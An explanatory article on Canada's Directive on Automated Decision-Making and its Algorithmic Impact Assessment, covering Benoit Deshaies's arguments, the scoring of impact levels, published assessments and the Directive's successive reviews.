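# Benoit Deshaies on Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and algorithmic impact assessment

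## Benoit Deshaies and his case for oversight by level of risk

Benoit Deshaies is a Canadian federal official known for his work on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive), the rules that government departments follow when software makes decisions about people or helps to make them. The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019. Before a department starts using a system that the Directive covers, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact). The department's duties grow stricter as the level rises. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (the Secretariat), the central body that sets management rules for federal departments, maintains both the Directive and the AIA.

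By 2022 Deshaies was the Secretariat's acting director for data and artificial intelligence. In February 2024, Transport Canada and the Canada School of Public Service's *GC Data Conference 2024/speakers* (2024) listed him as Director of Responsible Data and Artificial Intelligence in the Office of the Chief Data Officer of Canada, which is part of the Secretariat. According to that listing, he oversees the development of the Directive and the AIA, and his team also publishes the federal guide on generative AI.

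That was his job five years after the Directive began, and it does not make him its author. The Secretariat had a first draft in 2018. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board and Minister of Digital Government, launched the finished version, as the Secretariat announced in *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*. When Deshaies said in 2022 that "we" had adopted the AIA three years earlier, he was speaking for an institution. His own contribution is easier to see in the later revisions. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* lists him, Omar Bitar and Dawn Hall as its authors.

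### What the Directive covers

The Directive is an instruction from the executive to its own departments, not an act of Parliament. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issues it under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act and a clause of the government's Policy on Service and Digital, according to the French edition, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive sur la prise de décisions automatisée* (2021). The government also enforces it internally. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) let the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure that the Act allowed and the Board considered appropriate. The assistant deputy minister (a senior civil servant) whose program uses the system has day-to-day responsibility.

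About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the directive. The Secretariat explains its scope in the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, and some of the exclusions are large. The directive doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the statute that created the agency. It also doesn't cover the Canadian Armed Forces, although it does cover the Department of National Defence. National security systems are formally exempt, but the Secretariat asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without harming security.

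The Directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that it has since changed significantly, for instance by improving their analytical capabilities or using them for a different group of clients (the people and businesses that a decision concerns). Security patches and routine maintenance do not count as significant changes. The Directive does not cover research if none of the results are used in decisions about real clients. Even a small pilot is "in production" if its outputs feed into such decisions, and the department must comply.

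The central condition is that the system plays a part in an administrative decision. The 2023 text defines this as a decision that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or an order under the Crown's prerogative, and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit, admitting someone to Canada, authorising a drug for sale, appointing a person to a public service job and opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

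The Directive applies even if the software only produces a score, a recommendation or a summary that an officer reads before making the decision. Otherwise, a department could avoid the Directive by having an officer approve whatever the system proposed and saying that a human had decided.

The directive is often described as an AI policy, but it also covers plain rule-based software, because the test in the Secretariat's scope guide is whether a system assists or replaces human judgment, regardless of technique. Suppose experienced officers list the signs that they think make an application complex, and a programmer turns those signs into fixed rules. The directive covers the resulting program even though it involves no machine learning, because it replaces the officers' judgment, and an applicant it sorts wrongly is no better off because the code is simple. A program that rejects applicants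 under 18, an age set by regulation, replaces no one's judgment and so falls outside the directive. The same is true of software that calculates a fee from published prices or checks that every mandatory field on a form has an entry.

### What each impact level requires

The questionnaire's score determines the level, which in turn determines much of what the department must do. The table lists these duties as they appear in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft from the Directive's fourth review. The deputy head in the last row is the official in charge of a whole department.

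| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as level I | Notice that also points to the published explanation | Same as level III |
| Explanation | Public account of how the system works in general | Public account, plus individual reasons with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
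| Peer review | None | At least one outside expert | At least one outside expert | At least two outside experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human role | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | Same as level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as level III |
| Training | Role-based, at a high level | Same as level I | Recurring, and covers technical aspects | Same as level III |
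| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Gender-based Analysis Plus is the federal method for checking how a measure's effects differ by sex, gender, age, disability, ethnicity and other factors. From level II upward, individual reasons must cover the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output.

The Secretariat took comments on the draft until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish the new Directive late that spring, according to its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, cites a reporting clause that first appeared in the draft, which shows that the revision went through. But several clause numbers on that page match neither the draft nor the 2023 version, so the table is only a close guide to the current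 text. It is most reliable for levels III and IV. In both the 2023 version and the draft, a human makes the final decision at those levels, the deputy head approves level III systems and the Treasury Board approves level IV systems. The 2026 page also confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still increase with the level. The requirements for levels I and II changed more. In 2023, a level I system needed no notice and no training, and no one above the program had to approve a system at level I or II.

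Some duties apply at every level. Every department must consult its lawyers before developing a system, test the system, monitor its results, and tell clients how they can challenge a decision.

The requirements increase most between levels II and III. A level II system can refuse someone a benefit without an official looking at the case. At level III, an official must make the decision and the head of the department must approve the system. A project's answers therefore matter much more if it scores near that line than if it scores in the middle of a band. Peer review is a weaker check than its name suggests, because the permitted experts include a vendor under contract as well as university staff and government specialists. A department may therefore pay for its own review, though it must publish either the review or a plain-language summary.

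### The argument to the parliamentary group

Deshaies made his case for this design in 2022, at an online meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, an informal cross-party group in the British Parliament. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, published the transcript as *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, who chaired the meeting, said the Canadian Directive was the basis for his own bill on public sector algorithms.

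Deshaies said that an algorithm deployed in different settings will have "vastly different impacts". If so, a single set of rules for all algorithms would be too strict for trivial uses or too lenient for serious ones, and an overseer learns little from knowing what kind of algorithm a department has bought. The overseer also needs to know what decision it informs, whom the decision affects and whether they are vulnerable, how long the effects last and how easily they can be reversed. The AIA includes questions of this kind (around 80 at the time, by his count), and the answers determine the department's duties.

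He offered the group no worked example, but the Secretariat's later guidance on scope contains a good one. The Directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action on a case, but not one that directs clients to government websites, even though the two could run on the same model.

If duties follow from the assessment, a careless assessment produces the wrong duties, and most of what Deshaies called best practice guards against that. He said departments should do the AIA early in the design stage, while it can still change how the system works, rather than treat it as a final checklist. No single specialist can complete it, because its questions cover too many subjects. He wanted developers and any outside supplier to work on it with lawyers, privacy and policy staff, the managers who own the service, the people who will operate the system and, where possible, its clients.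 In a workplace, the operators would be managers and the clients would be the employees whom the decisions affect.

He also argued that departments must publish the results and that the whole process must be mandatory. Publication, he said, makes departments answerable, improves the quality of the answers and counters misinformation. The process must be mandatory because a project team under pressure to launch quickly and cheaply has good reason to skip a voluntary assessment. This argument for a mandatory process is probably the most persuasive part of the talk, because it rests on ordinary facts about how projects run and doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

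Deshaies offered less evidence that the scheme works. He told the group that the AIA had made departments much more aware of algorithmic harm, and that Canadians were getting better services because of it. He gave no figures for either claim, and his own team ran the tool. He also acknowledged that the framework was imperfect, and said his team had just finished a review with 11 recommendations for improving it.

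Another speaker, Brittany Smith, policy director of the American research institute Data & Society, pointed out that some harms emerge only after a system has become part of society, or show up only in aggregate. This is a problem for any scheme that fixes a system's duties before launch. Canada addresses it through monitoring and a duty to review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. But the impact level changes only when the department completes a new AIA. Smith also warned that companies would end up choosing the terms on which others judged their products. Canada partly addresses this concern by having the Secretariat write the questions, though the department that wants the system still answers them.

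Clement-Jones pointed out that Deshaies had not mentioned redress. Deshaies agreed that he should have, and replied that departments have to give clients opportunities for recourse. The wording in force at the time of the 2023 revision was slightly weaker, requiring departments to provide "any applicable recourse options that are available", which directs clients to existing routes of appeal without creating a new one.

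Deshaies also acknowledged that his team still had to work out where the Directive's boundary lay. Choosing which candidate gets a job is plainly an administrative decision, but using software to track employees' performance may not be. If a manager later uses the record to discipline someone, though, the tracking will have been a step towards a decision. This is a real difficulty for a policy whose scope depends on what counts as an administrative decision, and it would arise just as easily with surveillance of the public.

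### A questionnaire or a list

The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal at the time, offered an alternative that sorts systems largely by use. In the version that became law in 2024, the high-risk category covers AI in products already subject to safety law, such as cars and medical devices, as well as listed uses such as hiring, detecting exam fraud and predicting crime. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and allow for human oversight, according to the legal article *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Public authorities must also assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before deploying them.

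The EU also has impact assessments and adjusts duties to context. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight should be proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and setting. In the EU, a use on the list triggers the heavier duties by default, although the 2024 text exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. Canada instead bases the heavier duties on a score added up from many answers, and no single answer has to be decisive.

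One advantage of a list is that a named use counts as serious from the start, and anyone who wants lighter duties has to justify an exception. The EU's exception is a weak point because providers assess their own systems, but it does not cover listed systems that profile people, which always remain high-risk. An AI tool that profiles job applicants therefore carries the heavier duties even if its maker thinks it harmless. The questionnaire relies on a total score, so a system with one alarming feature can still be rated at a modest level if many other answers are reassuring. Unlike the list, however, it covers uses that legislators did not think to name, and it can separate minor uses from serious ones within the same field.

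Deshaies conceded a good deal of this when Clement-Jones asked what Canada might learn from others. He said that some uses raise concern from the outset, and that it would "probably" be worth attaching certain minimum controls to them automatically. He added that the Secretariat still thought the AIA a good approach and did not want to abandon it. The minimum controls would apply whatever a system's score. To take an example that is not his, facial recognition that picks people out for extra scrutiny could always require a human to make the final decision, even if the questionnaire put the system at level II. The idea seems sound and does little to weaken his argument, since it would only add duties. It had not entered the text by November 2024, when the Secretariat's draft still tied every graded duty to the AIA's level.

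American legislators had meanwhile moved towards his premise by accepting that context matters. Smith told the group that the 2019 version of the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would have required companies to assess high-risk systems. The 2022 version instead listed critical decisions, in fields such as housing, health care and finance, and covered the systems that companies use in making them. She thought this was an improvement because it is hard to call a system high-risk without considering the setting in which someone uses it.

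Deshaies thought the Canadian model would also be a very useful basis for regulating private companies, provided that the rules covered only automated systems that make or support decisions about people. He said that this was his personal view and that he was no expert on regulating industry. He expected EU law to matter a great deal to companies that sell into Europe, and less to how governments run their own operations.

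Deshaies said the Directive and the AIA had informed a national standard on the ethical use of automated decision systems, issued by the CIO Strategy Council, an accredited Canadian standards body. Private firms can apply the standard, which uses an "ethical impact assessment" in place of the AIA. Other levels of government in Canada had used the AIA questionnaire, which is free to copy under an open licence. Uruguay's government had it translated into Spanish and changed some of the questions to suit local conditions. This suggests that officials elsewhere found the AIA usable, though it is not evidence that the AIA prevents harm. Uruguay's changes are also what one would expect if risk depends as much on the setting as Deshaies says.

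## How the Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets an impact level

The AIA is an online form that anyone can open and try. A department completes it twice, once at the start of design and again before launch to check that the answers match the system it built. It then publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for open data.

While the Directive was still a proposal, the form had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. A later release, version 0.10.0, had around 80 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The current form has 106, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides into two separately scored groups. The 65 risk questions produce the raw impact score, which can reach 169 points. The 41 mitigation questions cover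 what the department has done about those risks and produce a mitigation score of up to 75 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, need for new legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether its outputs can be explained, whether it learns in use |
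| Decision | 1 | 8 | Kind of decision and line of business |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment; how long they last and whether they can be reversed |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
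| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 65 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **75** | |

The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV. In points, level II ends at 84 and level III begins at 87. The published bands use whole percentages, so the level for a score of 85 or 86 is unclear.

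The Secretariat sets a question's points by judging how much it matters compared with the others, and has adjusted the scoring as it added questions, Kate Kaye reported in her August 2024 article, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Kaye, of the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, had discussed the scoring that March with Deshaies and Dawn Hall, a policy adviser at the Secretariat.

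Those weights are policy choices. Surprisingly, the data questions carry slightly more points than the questions about what the decision does to people. A system with the worst possible answers in both the impact and decision areas would score 60 points for them, or 36% of the total. It would stay at level II unless it scored at least another 25 or so points for its data, its algorithm or the way the department runs the project. Most systems that make serious decisions will score those points, since they tend to use a lot of personal information. Still, a decision's seriousness cannot trigger the stricter duties by itself, which is odd for a scheme that Deshaies defends by arguing that the use matters more than the technology.

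Another weakness in the instructions is that a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it treats missing information as low risk. For example, if a team is buying a system and does not yet know whether the vendor can explain the system's outputs, it must select the answer that adds the fewest points. The second assessment should correct this, since by then the team ought to know. But the first assessment guides the consultations and safeguards that the department plans, and the team completes it when it knows least about its system.

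### What one mitigation point can do

If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points (60 of 75), it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Below that threshold, it deducts nothing.

A hypothetical system that ranks applications for a housing benefit has a raw impact score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts it at level III. It stays there with 59 mitigation points, but with 60 the department deducts 13.5 points from the impact score. That lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at level II. At that level, an official no longer has to make the final decision, and the head of the department no longer has to approve the system.

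The extra point could come from a small measure. In an assessment made with the older version 0.10.0, a department earned one point for consulting colleagues elsewhere in government and another for logging each time staff overrode the system. Both measures are sensible, but neither makes up for removing the official who would have looked at each case.

Some deduction is defensible, because 60 points is a demanding target and a department that reaches it has probably built a safer system than one with 20. The prospect of a lower level also gives project teams a reason to add safeguards early. But a threshold is a clumsy way to encourage this, because a team at 58 has a strong incentive to find whichever two points are easiest to get, while a team at 30 gains nothing from adding ten. The deduction also doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the risks that raised the score.

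The problem affects only some systems. The deduction lowers a system from level III to level II if its raw score is from 87 to 99, while a system that scores much above 100 remains at level III however good its safeguards are. But the level is already in doubt in the cases the deduction affects, and the change determines whether a human must make the decision. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would remove the incentive to look for a sixtieth point. The Secretariat could also keep the deduction but base the requirement for a human decision on the raw score alone.

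### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for employment insurance, has published an AIA for a model that sorts old benefit claims. Officers have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives. About 300,000 of these tasks come in each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the claims where it expects no change, subject to random spot checks, and give officers the ones where the benefit is more likely to change.

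According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the system received a raw impact score of 30, with no deduction, and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at level I. The department used version 0.10.0 of the form, so neither score can be compared with today's maximums.

Eighteen of the 30 points came from the questions about data. The department received four points each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other IT systems. The five questions about effects on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to all of them.

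Its reasons for those choices are thin. The same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload answers six questions, including why the model would have little effect on people's rights and why it would have little effect on their equality and privacy. Only the answer on economic interests deals with a possible harm. It puts the model's accuracy in identifying no-change claims at 90% and describes the worst error as marking a claim "no change" when the person was owed more. That person would lose money unless a spot check found the mistake or they asked about their file.

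Two of the department's other answers are hard to reconcile. It reported that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, but also that it uses the information in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point. The department earned another mitigation point for removing identifying details from personal information, but described its method only as "Create a primary key". That means giving each record a unique label, which does not by itself remove anything.

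Level I may still be the right result, because the model deals with terminated or dormant claims and an officer will redo the calculation if the client inquires. But no outside expert had to look at these answers, since peer review starts at level II. A department that underrates its system's impact can therefore avoid the review most likely to catch the error.

The objection to self-assessment is strongest here, and Deshaies acknowledged to Kaye that the published AIAs vary in quality, though he thought they had improved over five years. Many of the early ones had come from IT departments. Deshaies, whose background is in computer science, suggested that technical staff without knowledge of law, human rights or social effects might be poorly equipped to complete them. He repeated his advice to use mixed teams, and Hall said these had already improved the immigration department's assessments.

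The recommendation is sensible but has limits, as the benefits model shows. The department listed its legal, privacy, program policy, data governance and communications staff among those it had consulted, yet its answers still contained the repeated paragraph and the contradiction. Consulting these offices evidently does not ensure that they write or check the answers.

Deshaies also said that assessments tend to be more robust when departments work with his team, which held monthly online meetings to answer questions and comment on drafts. Departments did not have to take part. The Secretariat oversees compliance with the Directive and can ask for documents that support an answer. The possible penalties for breaking Treasury Board rules ranged from extra training to fines, but the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the Directive when Bitar and colleagues wrote the third review.

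### How many assessments exist

In February 2021, almost two years after the Directive took effect, departments had published only one AIA, and it came from the Treasury Board itself. Borthwick (2021) took that figure from the *Globe and Mail* in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. She also interviewed Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar at Concordia University who had taken part in consultations on the tool. He thought the tool was important, but wondered who was deciding which systems needed an assessment and whether departments took the duty seriously.

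By the third review, the total had risen to five. Bitar and colleagues, the team in charge of the Directive, attributed the low number to the April 2020 cut-off for new systems and to the pandemic response, which had taken up departments' staff. They added that many institutions might not have known about the Directive or understood which projects it covered. The early figures are therefore a poor measure of how much automation was going on.

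Kaye counted 22 assessments in 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. Hers appears to be the latest dated total, but departments have published more since. The Open Government Portal added an assessment of facial recognition in the passport program in August 2025. The newest entry found, dated 27 March 2026 in the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), is for a virtual assistant that supports staff handling federal employees' pay.

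In November 2025 the government released its first AI Register, an inventory of AI systems across federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. The difference between 409 and 22 is not a count of violations, because the two counts are more than a year apart, 44% of the registered systems were still in development, and 86% were for internal use, often for jobs such as searching documents or drafting text that need not involve any decision about a person. The register also includes systems at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the Directive does not cover.

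Even so, the register is not enough to answer McKelvey's question. To know whether departments are complying, an outsider would need a list of the systems that make or support administrative decisions, with the AIA for each or the reason there is none. The government used AIAs as one of its sources when it compiled the register, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. That source could not have helped it find systems for which departments never completed a required AIA.

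### The immigration department's assessments

The immigration department's AIAs are the main public source on how its automated systems work. One covers the system that sorts applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas by complexity. The system can automatically approve some applicants' eligibility, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer checks whether an applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, without seeing the sorting rules or the system's analysis.

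The assessment put the system at level II, a moderate impact, but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these ratings with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They also noted that the form leaves little room for explanation, since only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer. The department reported that it tested for bias and kept records of changes and overrides, but it had not published many of those documents.

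The rating of "little to no impact" on rights depends on what one compares the system with. The department pointed out that the system only sorts and approves applications, and stays within the law. This is a good defence if the concern is wrongful refusal, but an applicant may be more concerned about the wait. In posts the researchers collected, one applicant had a job offer that would not stay open for long, and another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. A system that speeds up simple applications helps the people who file them. Whether it slows down everyone else depends on how the department uses the time it saves, which the rating does not show.

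The Reddit evidence is suggestive at best. Of the 3,227 posts collected in September 2025, only about 5% fell into the three groups specifically about temporary resident visas. Posters could not know what the sorting system had done with their applications, and officers had issued the refusals they complained about. The posts do show that applicants wanted to know how much money or proof of family ties would be enough and how long they would have to wait, and the AIA gave them little help with either question.

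McKelvey had made this criticism more generally in 2021, when he told Borthwick that the questionnaire format might limit how well the tool could evaluate a system and that the score left room for interpretation. Alongside her interview, Kaye set out the World Privacy Forum's related worry that people can misread a score, especially without guidance, and that turning a complicated legal idea such as fairness into a number can strip away its context. Scoring is still useful because it gives every department the same starting point and lets outsiders find the answer they think is wrong, as long as the department publishes enough to judge it by.

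The useful material is often in the documents that accompany the AIA. For the visa system, the department also published a peer review by the National Research Council, the federal research agency. Das and colleagues learned from the review that the model was a decision tree, which reaches a result through branching tests that a person can follow. The reviewers had suggested also trying more complex methods, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain, which matters to anyone who may have to challenge the result.

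Will Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, had a similar experience. He had criticised the AIA process, and he and other lawyers had asked, with little success, for the Gender-based Analysis Plus reports behind the department's assessments. In early 2024, the department published one with its AIA for a system that sorts work permit applications from young people in an international exchange program. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. Tao called the publication "unheard of in terms of public disclosure", and Deshaies shared his post. A lawyer can use those three factors to decide what to look for in a client's file, which makes them far more useful than an impact level. A level I system such as the employment insurance model requires neither a peer review nor a Gender-based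 Analysis Plus, so the public may have only the department's own answers to judge it by.

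## The reviews that changed the Directive

The Directive requires the Secretariat to review it on a fixed schedule, and the Secretariat did so four times between 2020 and 2025. The first review clarified some requirements and tightened others on transparency and quality. The second produced guidance on interpreting the text, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Deshaies and two colleagues wrote the report for the third, which led to amendments in April 2023 that extended the Directive to decisions about the government's own employees.

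According to a disclaimer on the first page, Bitar and colleagues wrote the report to support consultations, and it gives the position of the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, not the official view of the government. It is therefore evidence only of what Deshaies and his two colleagues wanted. The proposals had to pass through consultation and senior committees before the Chief Information Officer of Canada and the Secretary of the Treasury Board approved them. The later documents of the review name no authors.

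### Hiring tools and federal employees

Until 2023 the Directive covered only services to clients outside the government, such as people applying for benefits. It did not protect public servants when software helped decide on their promotions.

Federal recruiters were already using such software. In a campaign to make the executive ranks more diverse, automated tools shortlisted candidates from behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies. The report's text does not name the department, but its references include National Defence's account of a recruitment campaign for visible minorities. They also include a *Globe and Mail* article whose headline reports the privacy commissioner's view that National Defence "skirted federal rules" in using AI. The AIA was not clearly one of those rules, since the team read the Directive as not requiring one for internal services such as hiring.

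As an example of what could go wrong, the team cited an experimental hiring system at Amazon. It was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down qualifications associated with women. The team warned that a human recruiter might not catch this, because people tend to treat a computer's output as objective. This is a problem for the Directive, whose main safeguard at levels III and IV is that a human makes the final decision.

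New York City had recently passed a law that makes employers audit hiring tools for bias and lets candidates ask for a different selection process. The Canadian team did not propose a similar opt-out. It noted that EU data protection law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions, but thought an equivalent federal right might need legislation.

Extending the Directive to internal services would cover security screening and staff awards as well as hiring. It would leave out most services that one department provides to another, such as email and data centres, because these rarely affect an individual employee's rights.

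It was harder to tell whether the Directive covered staff monitoring. Deshaies told the British parliamentary group in 2022 that tracking performance might not be an administrative decision until a manager used the record against someone. The Secretariat later proposed adding "monitoring" to the employment decisions listed in the AIA, but it said only that an automated decision about an employee's performance "may be subject" to the Directive. Deshaies's distinction therefore still matters, and a department can collect performance data for months before it has to decide whether the Directive applies.

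### From the first proposal to the adopted text

The team made 11 recommendations. The Secretariat invited comments on them from April 2022 and again from September, when there were 12. Catherine Luelo, then Chief Information Officer, announced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) that the amendments took effect on 25 April 2023. Departments had six months to apply them to new systems and a year to apply them to existing ones.

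| Subject | Gap | First proposal | Adopted in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal services | Directive covers only services to outside clients | Name internal services beside external ones | No limit by type of service |
| Systems that support a decision | The word "recommend" seems to exclude smaller roles | Replace "recommend" with "support" | Covers a decision "or a related assessment" |
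| Bias | Departments have to test only the data | Test the underlying model too | Same as proposed |
| Explanations | No definition of a "meaningful explanation" | Describe the system's role, data, criteria and output | Also give the main factors behind the decision and any recourse |
| Peer review | No duty to publish and no deadline | Publish a summary before launch | Publish the full review or a summary before launch |
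| Release of the AIA | No deadline | Before launch | Before launch, with scheduled updates afterwards |
| Reasons for automating | Departments need not justify automation | Eight new AIA questions | New AIA questions on reasons |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | AIA asks about it only for a system's data | None | Required from level II |

The largest change was to a clause that limited the Directive to external services. The team wanted to add internal services, and the Secretariat eventually removed the clause. The type of service no longer matters if the system plays a part in an administrative decision.

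The new wording on systems that support a decision changed the Directive's scope less than it seems to. Some departments had concluded from the word "recommend" that the Directive did not cover software with a smaller role. The team had always meant to include such software, even if it only recognises text in a client's documents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a set of slides for the autumn consultation, replaced the team's "support" with "related assessment". The Secretariat said this expressed the existing scope more clearly without changing it.

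The team borrowed from France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 for the directive's rules on explanations. French agencies must tell people who ask how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used, which parameters it applied to their case and, where appropriate, how much weight each parameter had. The Canadian directive had asked only for a "meaningful explanation", and departments kept asking the team what the phrase meant. They could read it generously or narrowly, so two clients with similar refusals might learn very different amounts.

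The team's first list of contents described the system more than the decision, and respondents doubted that clients would learn which factors had counted against them. In response, the Secretariat added the principal factors to the list. This is probably the most useful change to come from the consultation, because a refused applicant can do more with "your income was above the limit" than with a description of data sources.

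The rule on bias closed a gap. A model can treat people unfairly even if its data are accurate, because its designers choose its assumptions. For example, if they decide that a break in employment counts against a candidate, the model may disadvantage parents who took leave, even if the dates are correct. Departments already had to monitor results after launch, but by then some people would already have received decisions. The adopted clause requires departments to test the model for bias before launch. It sets no standard for passing, so a department could find bias and launch anyway without breaching the clause, although human rights law still applies.

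The team found that departments had published some AIAs only after the systems were in use. It thought clients should be able to read the assessment before a system affected them, and the adopted text requires this. Peer reviews were harder to publish, because a reviewer may have signed a non-disclosure agreement about a vendor's code, or the system may involve classified information. These are good reasons to allow a summary in some cases, but the adopted text allows one in every case, so a department can publish its own shorter version of an unflattering review.

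The team wrote the questions about reasons for automating out of concern that departments were adopting AI because it was popular. Shared Services Canada, the government's IT provider, had counted more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20. The team chose questions over a binding test because it thought general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently. Its draft questions covered what need the system would meet, whether the department had considered a manual process, and how effective the system would be, with "slightly effective" as the lowest possible answer. The Secretariat later added a question about trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's goals. A weak answer does not block a project, but outsiders can challenge it.

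The twelfth recommendation, a duty to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, was not in the report by Deshaies and his colleagues and first appeared in the Secretariat's autumn slides. The AIA already included a question about whether departments had applied the method to a system's data, but a department could answer yes without considering how the system's decisions affected different groups. The Secretariat exempted level I systems because it expected the analysis to find little of significance. This exemption has the same weakness as the peer review exemption, because it depends on the department's own answers.

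### The replies in autumn 2022

The Secretariat received 17 written submissions in the second round and summarised them in *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a separate document from the slides with almost the same title. Its percentages imply that ten submissions came from federal institutions, three from Agents of Parliament (independent officers such as the Auditor General), two from academics and two from unions. The Secretariat also held roundtables with groups including the Canadian Human Rights Commission and networks of federal employees. It reported that most respondents agreed with each recommendation or had no objection. That majority includes neutral replies, and most of the submissions came from inside the government, so the support is weaker than it sounds.

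Some respondents feared that automation would cost public servants their jobs or lead to unfair treatment. They wanted human oversight and consultation with unions before a department automated a service that affected staff. The Secretariat listed unions among the groups that the AIA prompts departments to consult, but departments can still automate a service without consulting them.

The consultation also broadened one of the new protections. Out of concern about office software, the Secretariat had proposed that AIAs consider the equality, dignity and autonomy of federal public servants, principles it took from a charter by the Institute for the Future of Work. After the replies, it added privacy and extended the wording to all individuals, so it also covered benefit claimants and visa applicants.

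Other respondents pointed out that the public could not tell whether departments were complying, and asked who would judge the answers in an AIA. They wanted open data on compliance and outside oversight. The Secretariat promised guidance and said it would check compliance with some of the transparency rules through its existing assessments of how well departments are managed. It left three suggestions for a future review: requiring disclosure of compliance data, letting clients ask for a service without automation, and reconsidering the weight of each AIA question.

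### Why the reviews became less frequent

The original Directive called for a review every six months. Bitar and colleagues wanted one every two years, mainly because the process was too slow to repeat every six months. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then federal use of AI had changed significantly. The team was also almost always working on at least one review, which left it less time to write guidance, contact departments and explain the rules.

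The team thought there was too little new evidence to justify such frequent reviews, because departments had published so few AIAs. It also argued that departments and clients needed rules stable enough to plan around. The record supports these arguments. A six-monthly schedule would have produced about six reviews by April 2022, but the Secretariat was only on its third.

With reviews every two years, a department could adopt a new kind of AI system well before the next one, so the adopted text lets the Chief Information Officer order a review at any time. An early review depends on one official's judgment, but the old rule had not produced quick changes either.

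### The fourth review

The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. Its documents name no authors, so its proposals are the Secretariat's and not specifically Deshaies's.

The revised Directive probably took effect on 24 June 2025, a date that also appears on the Secretariat's scope guide. According to Button's company blog post *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, departments had until 24 June 2026 to make systems from before 24 June 2025 comply. Only some of the changes proposed in November 2024 can be traced into the new rules.

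The clearest case is compliance reporting. Under the draft, the assistant deputy minister responsible for a system approves a summary of how its use is fair, effective, transparent and compliant with the Directive. The department sends this summary to the Secretariat before launch, and the Secretariat publishes an annual overview. The department's part of this proposal became a requirement, according to the current AIA page.

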